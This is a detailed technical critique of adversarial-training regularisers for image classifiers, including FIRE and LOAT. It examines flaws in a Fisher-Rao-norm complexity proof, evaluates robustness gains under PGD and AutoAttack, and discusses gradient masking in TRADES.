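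The bound m is close to |t| when the network is wrong. If class 3 is correct, |t| is 2.646 and m is 3, and doubling all the logits raises them to 5.914 and 6. When the network is right, the bound is loose and rises while |t| falls. If class 1 is correct, doubling the logits cuts |t| from 0.354 to 0.086 but raises m from 3 to 6. Keeping the factor $1-p_y$ would have avoided this, because the bound would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.12.

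The proof also contains an averaging error. The norm is a root mean square, but Yin and Ruan write it as the mean of |t| and bound that by the mean of m. A root mean square is never smaller than the mean of the absolute values and can be much larger. Suppose a network gives equal logits to all classes on 99 images and, on one more image, gives a wrong class a logit 10 above the rest. The mean of m is 0.1, but the root mean square of t is about 1, ten times the supposed upper bound.

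Taking the root mean square of m as well corrects the inequality. The printed version will usually hold anyway for a trained classifier, since m is far larger than |t| on the many images it classifies correctly.

### The ratio Γ and the complexity bounds

Yin and Ruan next average m separately over the clean training images that the network classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. Let $m_C$ and $m_M$ be these averages. Their central variable compares the two:

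$$\Gamma = \frac{m_C - m_M}{m_M}.$$

Γ is 1 if the gaps average 10 on correctly classified images and 5 on the others, and 0 if the two averages are equal. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves Γ unchanged.

Let N be the number of training images, a the share of them that the network classifies correctly, and K the number of classes. The theorem concerns the set of networks whose Fisher-Rao norm is at most L times $\bar m$, where $\bar m$ is the average of m over all training images. In slightly rearranged form, it puts the Rademacher complexity of their cross-entropy losses between approximate limits:

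$$\frac{s\ln K - \sqrt{a}\,\bar m}{\sqrt N} \;\lesssim\; R_N \;\lesssim\; \frac{s\ln K + \sqrt{1-a}\,\bar m}{\sqrt N}, \qquad s = \sqrt a + \sqrt{1-a}.$$

Yin and Ruan write $m_M(1+a\Gamma)$ instead of $\bar m$. The two are equal, because the first expands to $a\,m_C + (1-a)\,m_M$. The limits in the theorem therefore depend only on the accuracy and the overall average gap, not separately on Γ.

With 4,000 images, ten classes, 90% of images correct, $m_C = 10$ and $m_M = 5$, the average gap is 9.5 and the limits are −0.096 and 0.094. Doubling the logits leaves Γ at 1 but moves the limits to −0.239 and 0.141. Rademacher complexity can't be negative, so the lower limit is uninformative in both cases. At 90% accuracy, the lower limit is positive only if the average gap is below about 3.1, and a network trained to a low loss will normally have a larger gap.

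Even a correct version of these limits wouldn't bound the loss on new images. The standard guarantee that links Rademacher complexity to test loss requires a loss with a maximum value, and cross-entropy has none. Yin and Ruan acknowledge this and treat the complexity as a guide to generalisation instead.

### Where the proof fails

The proof applies Rademacher complexity, which uses random signs $s_i$, to the losses of the networks in the set. For the wrongly classified images, Yin and Ruan stop maximising over networks and replace each loss with an upper bound of $\ln K + \bar m$. This leaves the bound times the expected sum of the signs, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i s_i]$. They consider it "very likely" that the absolute value of this expectation lies between zero and the number of images, and set it to the square root of that number. For the lower bound, they also need the expectation to be positive.

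The expectation is zero because each sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability. *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints* (2023) uses this fact in a routine step of a proof to show that a set containing a single fixed function has a Rademacher complexity of zero. Taken literally, Yin and Ruan's calculation would give zero for every set of networks.

The expected absolute value of the sum does grow with the square root of N. It appears when the set contains at least two functions, because the choice between them can then depend on the signs. *Permutational Rademacher Complexity* (2015) works out a simple case, a set with only the constant functions 0 and 1. Under that paper's definition, which includes an extra factor of 2, the complexity lies between $1/\sqrt{2N}$ and $2/\sqrt N$, or between 0.011 and 0.032 for 4,000 images. Yin and Ruan's arithmetic would work with the expected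 absolute value, but the argument would then cover only networks whose loss is the same on every image.

A second error is harder to repair. The theorem bounds the Fisher-Rao norm of the networks in the set, but the proof needs a bound on their logit gaps. The lemma shows that small gaps imply a small norm, and the converse is false. If a network gives logits (300, 100, 0) to an image of class 1, that image adds practically nothing to the norm, but m is 300.

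The upper limit is wrong for networks large enough to memorise their training set. In the example above, the set contains networks whose root mean square of t is at most 9.5, with the norm measured on the training images, as Yin and Ruan do. For any choice of signs, some large network classifies every image with a negative sign correctly and confidently, so its loss on those images is close to zero. On the images with a positive sign, which are about half of the total, it puts one wrong class 13.4 above the rest, so its loss is about 13.4. The root mean square of t is then 13.4/√2 = 9.5, so the network belongs to the set. Its score is about half of 13.4, or 6.7, which is roughly 70 times the theorem's upper limit of 0.094.

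Adding images doesn't lower this score as long as the network can still memorise them, but the theorem's limit shrinks with √N. The widest network that Yin and Ruan trained, an MLP with one hidden layer of 5,000 units, is large enough to memorise the 4,000 images in their experiments.

Liang and colleagues proved a direct bound only for deep linear networks. Yin and Ruan's theorem would have given a similar bound for ReLU networks, but memorisation rules it out.

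### How Γ behaves in small networks

Yin and Ruan's experiments don't depend on the proof. They trained one-hidden-layer MLPs with 50 to 5,000 hidden units on 4,000 MNIST images, with λ as the weight on attacked images. They plotted $m_M$ against $m_C$ during training and fitted a straight line for each width and each λ.

| Change | Slope of $m_M$ against $m_C$ | Γ implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|
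| Hidden units from 50 to 5,000 | 0.73 to 0.55 | 0.37 to 0.82 |
| λ from 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 0.25 |

The last column assumes that each line passes through the origin. Wider networks have a higher Γ. Networks that train more on attacked images have a lower Γ, which means that PGD-AT brings the logit gaps on right and wrong predictions closer together.

*Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proves that the average Fisher-Rao norm stops depending on width in very wide networks, as Liang and colleagues had conjectured from experiments. The ratio Γ keeps rising with width, so it measures something other than the norm.

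To see how Γ relates to the loss gap, Yin and Ruan varied the number of hidden units, varied λ from 0.1 to 1, and stopped training after 10 or 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). They used three combinations of architecture and dataset, with 4,000 training images from MNIST or 10,000 from CIFAR-10. A higher Γ tended to go with a larger loss gap after 10 epochs, but with a smaller one after 1,000.

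The abstract describes Γ as highly correlated with the loss gap, but the discussion of the plots calls the correlations rough, broad or general, and the paper gives no coefficients. Two stopping points also can't show when the sign changes.

Yin and Ruan consider the reversal consistent with their theorem. Early in training, when most predictions are wrong, the upper limit on complexity is more sensitive to Γ than the lower limit. The lower limit becomes the more sensitive one later, when most predictions are right. They infer that a high Γ should go with a large loss gap at first and a small one at the end.

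This inference would fail even if the theorem were true. If $m_M$ and the accuracy stay fixed, the upper limit rises with Γ throughout training, though more slowly near the end. The lower limit falls as Γ rises, but this only allows the complexity to be smaller and doesn't force it to be.

The negative correlation after 1,000 epochs may have a simpler explanation. Raising λ lowers Γ and usually raises the clean loss. Across networks trained with different values of λ, Γ and the clean loss would therefore be negatively correlated even if Γ had no effect on generalisation. Jiang and colleagues warned about this kind of evidence when they tested complexity measures.

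Measuring loss instead of accuracy may also matter. A network trained for 1,000 epochs on 4,000 images can become very confident, and becoming more confident in its mistakes raises cross-entropy without adding errors. Some of the change between 10 and 1,000 epochs could therefore reflect rising clean loss in the ordinary networks that Yin and Ruan compare with the adversarially trained ones.

### From Γ to a penalty on probabilities

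The experiments suggest lowering Γ early in training and raising it late. Yin and Ruan therefore penalise $m_C - m_M$ at the start and $m_M - m_C$ at the end. They consider it infeasible to optimise these quantities directly, so they replace them in four steps.

1. The average gap between the correct logit and the others takes the place of the largest gap.
2. Softmax probabilities take the place of logits, as in the squared-error version of TRADES.
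3. Squared differences take the place of absolute ones, because they are smoother.
4. The average probability of the wrong classes takes the place of the correct class's probability.

After the third step, the quantity for one image is P, the average squared difference between the correct class's probability and each of the others. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$P = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}(p_k - p_y)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}(p_k-\bar p)^2}_{V} + (p_y-\bar p)^2, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1-p_y}{K-1}.$$

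The fourth step keeps only V, the variance of the wrong-class probabilities. V is zero when the network spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong classes, and largest when one wrong class gets all of it.

Yin and Ruan justify V as a lower bound on P. For wrong predictions, they assume that the correct class's probability is similar to those of the other classes. The identity makes this assumption unnecessary, since V can never exceed P. But lowering V in training needn't lower P, and the bound is often very loose here. The table follows the running example through the derivation.

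| Quantity | Class 1 correct, logits (3, 1, 0) | Class 1 correct, logits (6, 2, 0) | Class 3 correct, logits (3, 1, 0) | Class 3 correct, logits (6, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm term, \|t\| | 0.354 | 0.086 | 2.646 | 5.914 |
| Largest logit gap, m | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Squared differences, P | 0.588 | 0.940 | 0.324 | 0.478 |
| Variance of wrong classes, V | 0.0013 | 0.00006 | 0.133 | 0.231 |

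When the network classifies an image correctly, V is about 0.2% of P for the smaller logits and less than 0.01% for the larger ones. V also falls as m rises, so a penalty that lowers V on these images can do so by making the network more confident, which widens the logit gap that the penalty is meant to narrow. On wrong predictions, V and m rise together.

V happens to track the norm better than m does. Doubling the logits lowers both |t| and V when the network is right and raises both when it is wrong. They agree for correct predictions because the loose bound reversed the direction of the change and the fourth step reversed it back. This agreement holds only for changes in the scale of the logits, since moving probability from one wrong class to another can change V and |t| in different ways.

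### SLORE and LORE

LOAT has two variants. SLORE, the simpler one, averages V over the correctly classified clean images in a batch to get $V_C$, and over the wrongly classified ones to get $V_M$. With $L_{AT}$ for the loss of the underlying method, such as PGD-AT, TRADES or MART, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ for two breakpoints, the loss is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{up to epoch } E_1:&\quad L_{AT} + \tau\,(V_C - V_M)\\
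\text{between them:}&\quad L_{AT}\\
\text{from epoch } E_2:&\quad L_{AT} + \tau\,(V_M - V_C).
\end{aligned}$$

Yin and Ruan were concerned that these penalties could pull the clean predictions towards an unsuitable distribution and so reduce robustness. Their second variant, LORE, adds adversarial logit pairing, an earlier technique that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked copy. In the early phase the added term is

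$$\gamma\cdot\frac{1}{N_M}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\;\sum_k\big(p_k(x)-p_k(x')\big)^2,$$

which covers only the $N_M$ clean images that the network gets wrong. In the late phase the same term covers the correctly classified images instead.

Despite its name, the term compares probabilities, not logits. It has the same form as the penalty in squared-error TRADES, but Yin and Ruan give it a much smaller weight, setting γ to 0.05, compared with 6 for β. When the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, adding LORE's late term to squared-error TRADES is almost equivalent to raising β from 6 to 6.05. PGD-AT has no such penalty, so the term adds a new but weak one.

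All the experiments use τ = 1. The breakpoints restrict the penalties to a small part of training.

| Training | Total epochs | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | Epochs with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | 110 | 1 | 100 | 12 |
| WRN-34-10 | 110 | 1 | 85 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 with a million generated images | 100 | 1 | 90 | 12 |

The extra computation is small. One epoch of PGD-AT on ResNet-18 took 158 seconds without the penalty and 160 with SLORE.

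The breakpoints match the MLP experiments fairly well in the number of images processed. Ten epochs on 4,000 images amount to 40,000 images, slightly less than one pass through CIFAR-10's training set, and 1,000 epochs amount to 80 passes. But Yin and Ruan don't report measuring Γ in the residual networks, so it isn't known whether or when its correlation with the loss gap changes sign there.

In the first epoch, SLORE rewards a high $V_M$, which encourages the network to concentrate probability on one wrong class when it makes a mistake. This weakly opposes the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a prediction gives the correct class 10%, one wrong class 50% and eight others 5% each. Cross-entropy pushes the top wrong logit down with a gradient of 0.5. If nearly all predictions are still wrong, the reward pushes that logit up with a gradient of 0.024, about a twentieth as strong.

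In the last epochs the signs change, and SLORE penalises mistakes that favour one wrong class. The penalty is now much stronger for each image because $V_M$ averages over only the wrong predictions. When 5% of the images are wrong, each counts 20 times as much in $V_M$ as in the ordinary average. In the same example, the penalty's gradient on the top wrong logit is about as large as that of cross-entropy.

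The other half of the late penalty rewards uneven wrong-class probabilities on correct predictions. Training can increase this unevenness by leaving more probability with the wrong classes, so this half discourages extreme confidence. Its effect is small, since with ten classes V can't exceed 0.001 once the correct class has 90% of the probability.

Averaging over wrong predictions also fails when a batch contains no mistakes, because computing $V_M$ would then require dividing by zero. Yin and Ruan's WRN-34-10 got 99.90% of its clean training images right after PGD-AT, and at that accuracy about seven out of eight batches of 128 images have no mistakes. The published algorithm doesn't specify what to do with such batches.

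### What still motivates the method

Without the theorem, the case for LOAT depends on the rough correlations in MLPs and the direct effect of the penalty. The rationale for the late phase is more plausible. Mistakes account for most of a classifier's Fisher-Rao norm, so penalising mistakes that concentrate probability on one wrong class should usually lower it. The late penalty also has a similar effect to the softer labels that helped Lee and colleagues with hard images. This similarity is a reason to test the method, though it would apply equally to a penalty unrelated to the norm.

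The early phase has no comparable support. Its only basis is the positive correlation after 10 epochs, and it rewards confident mistakes, which should raise the norm.

The ablation experiments, which remove parts of the method, don't settle whether both phases are necessary. With PGD-AT on ResNet-18, using SLORE only in the first epoch changed accuracy under PGD-20 by −1.08 points, and using it only in the last epochs changed it by +0.24. Using it in both phases gave +1.56, whereas the separate changes add up to −0.84. The phases might reinforce each other, but the first lasts only one epoch, so the 2.4-point gap could also be variation between runs. Yin and Ruan didn't report a version that keeps the same sign in both phases, which would be the most direct test of the reversal.

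Some of the ablation figures are also unreliable. For MART with LORE, the first-phase-only results are identical in all five columns to the results with only the penalty on correct predictions. The last-phase-only results likewise match those with only the penalty on wrong predictions. These are different experiments, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying mistake.

Yin and Ruan list two limitations. Their theory covers MLPs, but their main experiments use residual networks. They also say the choice of $E_1$, $E_2$, τ and γ is crucial because it can change the results significantly. To address the first limitation, they plan to use knowledge distillation, training an MLP to imitate a residual block or a stack of transformer layers, with matching numbers of layers and units. This could bring the theory closer to the networks people use, but they would first need a new proof,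 because the current one fails even for MLPs.

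## Do the gains reported for FIRE and LOAT hold under strong attacks?

Picot and colleagues tested FIRE with AutoAttack throughout, so the main doubt about its reported gains is whether the baseline models were as good as they could have been. Yin and Ruan tested LOAT mostly with FGSM and PGD. Where they also ran AutoAttack, many of the gains in robustness shrank or turned into losses.

### FIRE against TRADES

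Picot and colleagues trained a network five times with each loss, using a small convolutional network on MNIST and WRN-34-10 on the other datasets. They set λ = 12 for FIRE and β = 6 for TRADES and kept all other settings the same. They also retrained TRADES on CIFAR-10 with its published code. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between runs.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
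|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES, same settings as FIRE | 85.84 ± 0.31 | 50.47 ± 0.36 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TRADES, published code | 84.79 ± 0.24 | 52.12 ± 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | FIRE | 85.98 ± 0.09 | 51.45 ± 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | TRADES, same settings as FIRE | 59.62 ± 0.42 | 25.89 ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | FIRE | 61.03 ± 0.21 | 26.42 ± 0.21 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | TRADES, same settings as FIRE | 99.27 ± 0.03 | 94.27 ± 0.18 |
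| MNIST, 0.3 | FIRE | 99.22 ± 0.02 | 94.44 ± 0.14 |

With matched settings on CIFAR-10, FIRE has the same clean accuracy as TRADES, and its robust accuracy is 0.98 points higher. This gain is nearly three times the standard deviation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

But the settings matter more than the loss. Changing them moved the robust accuracy of TRADES by 1.65 points, more than the gain from FIRE. Compared with the published TRADES, FIRE has 1.19 points more clean accuracy and 0.67 points less robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, lowering β raised clean accuracy and reduced robust accuracy in a similar ratio, so TRADES with a slightly lower β might have performed about as well as FIRE.

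The CIFAR-100 results are more favourable to FIRE, which leads on both measures, by 1.41 and 0.53 points. Picot and colleagues chose λ on CIFAR-10, so they didn't tune it to CIFAR-100. However, they give no CIFAR-100 result for TRADES with its published code, the baseline that FIRE failed to beat on both measures on CIFAR-10.

The gains claimed in the paper are somewhat larger than these figures. The abstract describes a simultaneous improvement of up to 1% in clean and robust accuracy, but in the matched tests neither CIFAR dataset gains a full point on both. The introduction mentions up to roughly 2% more robust accuracy than with the KL penalty, which fits only as a relative gain, since 0.98 points is about 2% of 50.47.

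### The strength of FIRE's penalty

As printed, FIRE's penalty at λ = 12 is about four times as strong as TRADES's at β = 6, yet the matched networks have almost the same clean accuracy.

A difference between the formula and the training code could explain this. The formula for d is twice an arccosine. If the code left out the factor of 2, its squared distance would be a quarter of the printed one, and the two penalties would match for small changes. This is a guess, and the penalty's weak effect on confident flips might be part of the explanation instead. Either way, anyone who implements FIRE from the printed formula should retune λ rather than copy the value of 12.

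The comparison of whole trade-off curves on ResNet-18 avoids the problem of matching weights, but the networks in that study were weak. The most robust network trained with FIRE had 43.57% robust accuracy, while Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with ordinary TRADES, reached 49.14% under AutoAttack with slightly higher clean accuracy. The study's low learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate in the main CIFAR experiments, may explain the gap. FIRE led by at most one percentage point in this comparison, and that lead may disappear with better training.

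### FIRE against other methods

On CIFAR-10, PGD-AT with the early stopping of Rice and colleagues performed as well as FIRE. Picot and colleagues measured 85.64% clean and 51.72% robust accuracy for early-stopped PGD-AT, with a standard deviation of about 0.55 on each. They rank FIRE first by the average of the two accuracies, 68.72% against 68.68%, but the 0.04-point lead is far smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, FIRE beat early-stopped PGD-AT by 1.81 points of clean accuracy and 0.43 points of robust accuracy.

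Adding FIRE to stronger methods produced smaller gains. Self-adaptive training, which softens the labels as training proceeds, reached 83.39% clean and 53.11% robust accuracy alone, and 83.70% and 53.26% with FIRE. Carmon and colleagues' method, which uses 500,000 extra images, reached 89.49% clean and 59.69% robust accuracy on WRN-28-10, compared with 89.73% and 59.97% for FIRE on the same data. These differences of 0.15 to 0.31 points are no larger than the typical standard deviation between runs.

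The squared Hellinger distance ranks all changes in prediction in the same order as the Fisher-Rao distance, so it can be used to check whether the geometry is responsible for FIRE's gains. On CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 trained with the Hellinger penalty reached 85.96% clean and 50.52% robust accuracy, almost the same as matched TRADES and 0.93 points less robust than FIRE. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.84 points less robust than FIRE. The ordering therefore can't explain the gain, which leaves the penalty's shape or strength. Picot and colleagues don't state the weight they put on the Hellinger penalty, so it is hard to tell which.

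FIRE also trained about 20% faster than matched TRADES, taking 11 hours instead of nearly 14. Picot and colleagues attribute this to FIRE's loss using five operations where KL uses six. One fewer operation is unlikely to save almost three hours, because either loss processes only ten numbers per image, while each of the ten attack steps runs the whole network forwards and backwards. Some other difference in the code is a more likely cause.

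### LOAT on CIFAR-10 under FGSM and PGD

Yin and Ruan added SLORE and LORE to existing methods on three networks. Their main CIFAR-10 experiments have no AutoAttack results, so PGD-20 is the strongest attack they report there. The table gives each method's clean and PGD-20 accuracy in percent, and the changes in percentage points when LOAT is added.

| Method | Network | Clean, PGD-20 | Change with SLORE | Change with LORE |
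|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | ResNet-18 | 82.23, 52.00 | +0.06, −2.23 | +0.28, −1.57 |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 83.38, 52.39 | +0.69, −0.24 | +0.43, −0.05 |
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.57, 48.15 | +0.65, −0.55 | +0.57, −0.31 |
| Squared-error TRADES | ResNet-18 | 82.95, 52.71 | +0.06, −0.75 | −0.22, −1.68 |
| MART | ResNet-18 | 80.61, 51.65 | +0.20, +0.24 | +0.92, +0.50 |
| MART | ResNet-50 | 80.49, 51.62 | +0.80, −0.39 | +0.05, +0.38 |
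| MART | WRN-34-10 | 84.36, 58.34 | +0.81, +0.76 | +0.64, +1.30 |
| PGD-AT | ResNet-18 | 83.19, 44.94 | +0.22, +1.56 | +0.06, +0.36 |
| PGD-AT | ResNet-50 | 82.92, 46.03 | 0.00, +2.11 | +0.13, +2.95 |
| PGD-AT | WRN-34-10 | 84.47, 43.68 | +0.21, +1.11 | +0.82, +1.11 |

LOAT lowered the PGD-20 accuracy of both kinds of TRADES in all eight comparisons. It raised the PGD-20 accuracy of PGD-AT in all six comparisons, with little change in clean accuracy, and that of MART in five of six.

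Yin and Ruan support their claim for TRADES with FGSM instead. On ResNet-18, adding SLORE raised accuracy under FGSM from 57.89% to 62.19%, and adding LORE raised it to 62.47%. Under PGD-20, accuracy fell from 52.00% to 49.77% with SLORE and 50.43% with LORE. FGSM takes one gradient step and PGD-20 takes twenty, so the regularisers most likely made the single step less effective at finding adversarial examples, rather than reducing how many exist. The ResNet-18 baseline may also be unusual. On ResNet-50, plain TRADES already scored 64.53% under FGSM, and SLORE lowered this slightly.

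The gains for PGD-AT look better, but they start from weak baselines. On WRN-34-10, PGD-AT fitted almost all the clean training images but scored only 43.68% under PGD-20, a sign of robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues gained about 8 points from early stopping, while LOAT gains 1.11. The TRADES baseline is also weak. It scored 48.15% under PGD-20, while Picot and colleagues measured 50.47% and 52.12% for their two versions of this network under the stronger AutoAttack, at similar clean accuracy.

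With MART on WRN-34-10, accuracy was 68.26% under FGSM but 71.55% under PGD-7, although a seven-step attack should do more damage than a one-step attack. Accuracy fell to 58.34% under PGD-20. The same reversal between FGSM and PGD-7 appears with SLORE and LORE, so a single copying error can't explain it. PGD probably failed on many images, and the true robust accuracy could be much lower.

Yin and Ruan also added LOAT to PGD-AT combined with S2O, a regulariser based on statistics of the weights. On WRN-34-10, LORE raised clean accuracy from 85.57% to 86.69% and accuracy under PGD-40 from 46.78% to 47.82%. SLORE raised them to 86.97% and 47.23%. The robustness gains were again shown only under PGD.

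### LOAT under AutoAttack

Yin and Ruan ran AutoAttack on networks they trained on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images. They used PreResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 variant) and WRN-28-10, with β fixed at 5. Each cell in the table lists clean, PGD-40 and AutoAttack accuracy, in that order. The figures are percentages for the original method and changes in percentage points for SLORE and LORE.

| Method | Network | Original | Change with SLORE | Change with LORE |
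|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | PreResNet-18 | 86.17, 58.47, 54.65 | +2.18, +0.53, −0.89 | +2.29, +0.53, −0.78 |
| Squared-error TRADES | PreResNet-18 | 86.52, 59.74, 54.61 | +2.42, −0.87, −2.20 | +0.33, +0.34, +0.45 |
| MART | PreResNet-18 | 84.86, 58.51, 51.70 | +1.43, +3.60, +0.26 | +2.19, +3.16, +0.22 |
| TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 88.87, 63.16, 59.44 | +1.49, −0.21, −1.32 | +1.80, +0.41, −0.70 |
| Squared-error TRADES | WRN-28-10 | 88.66, 63.78, 58.85 | +2.16, −0.69, −1.99 | +0.79, +0.39, +0.69 |
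| MART | WRN-28-10 | 88.83, 62.91, 57.08 | +0.99, +2.87, +0.36 | +1.35, +3.12, +0.99 |

Clean accuracy rose in all 12 comparisons, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose in only six. With TRADES, LORE seemed to make both networks more robust under PGD-40, but it made them less robust under AutoAttack. With MART, the gains were about three points under PGD-40 but less than one under AutoAttack.

LOAT widened the gap between accuracy under PGD-40 and under AutoAttack by one to three points in ten of the 12 comparisons. The exceptions are the two with squared-error TRADES and LORE. Yin and Ruan report no AutoAttack figure for PGD-AT, the method for which LOAT looked most consistent. LOAT's gains for PGD-AT under PGD-20 were between 0.36 and 2.95 points, so AutoAttack could remove most of them if LOAT widens the gap there as well.

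Adding LORE to TRADES on WRN-28-10 raised clean accuracy from 88.87% to 90.67% but lowered robust accuracy from 59.44% to 58.74%. Lowering β would probably have given a similar gain with less loss of robustness, since Pang and colleagues did this on the same kind of network without lowering robust accuracy. Yin and Ruan didn't test a range of β values, so they can't rule out that LOAT only moves TRADES along its existing trade-off curve instead of improving the trade-off.

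The best result for LOAT is squared-error TRADES with LORE on WRN-28-10, which gained 0.79 points of clean accuracy to reach 89.45% and 0.69 points of robust accuracy to reach 59.54%. Both are slightly better than plain TRADES. MART with LORE gained more, but it started from a lower point and reached 90.18% clean and 58.07% robust accuracy.

Yin and Ruan emphasise LORE's gains for squared-error TRADES under AutoAttack, but SLORE reduced the robust accuracy of the same models by about two points. Reporting the better of two variants after seeing the test results exaggerates the gain a user should expect, unless the user can tell beforehand which variant will work.

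### Other datasets and longer training

On CIFAR-100, again with a million generated images, LOAT made almost no difference to robustness. Yin and Ruan tested the same two networks and three methods. Across the 12 comparisons, accuracy under AutoAttack rose six times and fell six times, with changes from −0.45 to +0.42 points. Clean accuracy rose most for TRADES with LORE on WRN-28-10, from 65.41% to 66.62%, while robust accuracy fell from 33.02% to 32.61%.

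Yin and Ruan ran each experiment three times but don't report the variation between runs. Picot and colleagues found standard deviations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 points for AutoAttack. If LOAT's runs vary as much, averages over three runs could easily differ by half a point by chance. Of the 24 AutoAttack comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, eight show a change of more than half a point, and six of those are losses.

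On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Yin and Ruan used two of AutoAttack's components instead of the full set. The stronger one is a version of Auto-PGD that aims at particular wrong classes. Under this attack, TRADES on PreResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 21.96%, which fell to 21.59% with SLORE and 21.68% with LORE. MART rose from 21.51% to 22.54% with SLORE, which also raised its clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but fell to 21.26% with LORE. SLORE was not the variant that helped MART most on WRN-28-10 with CIFAR-10.

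Training for 400 epochs instead of 100 changed the CIFAR-10 results more than LOAT did. The table gives accuracies, in percent, for PreResNet-18 with generated images.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 100 | 86.17 | 54.65 |
| TRADES + LORE | 100 | 88.46 | 53.87 |
| TRADES | 400 | 88.45 | 58.21 |
| TRADES + SLORE | 400 | 86.12 | 57.76 |
| TRADES + LORE | 400 | 90.26 | 56.51 |
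| MART | 400 | 88.35 | 53.92 |
| MART + SLORE | 400 | 88.15 | 54.74 |
| MART + LORE | 400 | 89.08 | 55.28 |

Plain TRADES trained for 400 epochs had the same clean accuracy as TRADES with LORE trained for 100, and its robust accuracy was 4.34 points higher. The longer run takes four times as much computation, so LORE could still appeal to someone who lacks the computing resources for it and cares mostly about clean accuracy. At 400 epochs, LORE raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 1.81 points and lowered its robust accuracy by 1.70, a worse trade-off than at 100 epochs. SLORE lowered both. LORE improved MART on both measures, by 0.73 and 1.36 points, but MART with LORE was still less robust than any of the TRADES models.

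### The collapse on SVHN and gradient masking

The SVHN results are much stranger. Yin and Ruan trained the networks with a million generated images and tested them at 8/255. The table gives the accuracies of some of the models in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-18 | TRADES | 96.57 | 53.84 | 36.21 |
| PreResNet-18 | TRADES + SLORE | 96.14 | 57.85 | 38.58 |
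| PreResNet-18 | TRADES + LORE | 97.39 | 47.33 | 9.64 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 97.69 | 54.75 | 15.17 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES + SLORE | 95.67 | 67.01 | 49.25 |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES + LORE | 97.66 | 37.51 | 10.79 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART | 97.23 | 49.89 | 22.89 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART + SLORE | 93.97 | 63.82 | 53.26 |
| WRN-28-10 | MART + LORE | 96.30 | 70.76 | 9.03 |

On PreResNet-18, TRADES with LORE classified 47.33% of the test images correctly under PGD-40 and 9.64% under AutoAttack. For MART with LORE on WRN-28-10, the gap between the two attacks was more than 60 points. Of the 15 SVHN models that Yin and Ruan tested, eight scored below 20% under AutoAttack, although their PGD-40 accuracies ranged from 37.51% to 73.38%. A gap of a few points is normal, as the CIFAR-10 figures show, but gaps this large suggest gradient masking.

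Gradient masking makes gradient-based attacks fail, so a model looks more robust than it is. If the loss is flat around an image, or so jagged that its slope at one point is a poor guide to its slope nearby, PGD gets stuck and misses adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. An attack that doesn't use gradients can still find them. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so a black-box attack that does much better than PGD is strong evidence of masking.

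TRADES can develop this problem without any added regulariser. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained two networks on CIFAR-100 with settings that differed only in the random seed. The table gives their accuracies in percent. Square Attack is the component of AutoAttack that uses no gradients.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
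|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63 | 24.41 | 24.26 | 20.27 |
| Unstable | 55.93 | 28.72 | 12.15 | 10.42 |

The unstable network has higher clean and PGD-10 accuracy than the regular one, but it is half as robust under AutoAttack. Choosing between them by PGD accuracy would therefore select the less robust network.

Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times for each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD-10 was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten were unstable at a batch size of 128, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 6, at most one run in ten was unstable. Lowering β to improve the clean accuracy of TRADES therefore also raises the risk that PGD will overstate its robustness.

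To detect masking during training, they used a measure of how far the attack is from having converged:

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\langle\, x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x L(x^k)\,\big\rangle$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after k attack steps. The formula uses the slope of the loss at that point to estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. For example, if a colour value may lie between 112 and 128 and the slope there is positive, it adds twice the slope to the total when the attack has left it at 126, and nothing at 128. A low total means that, by this estimate, the attack can raise the loss only slightly further.

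In the unstable run, this measure jumped within a single epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely moved. The gradient of the KL term spiked at the same time, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed fairly steady. In some epochs the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to the attack that TRADES uses in training. Some runs recovered on their own, with a slight fall in clean accuracy. They propose adding random noise to the images whenever the measure passes a threshold.

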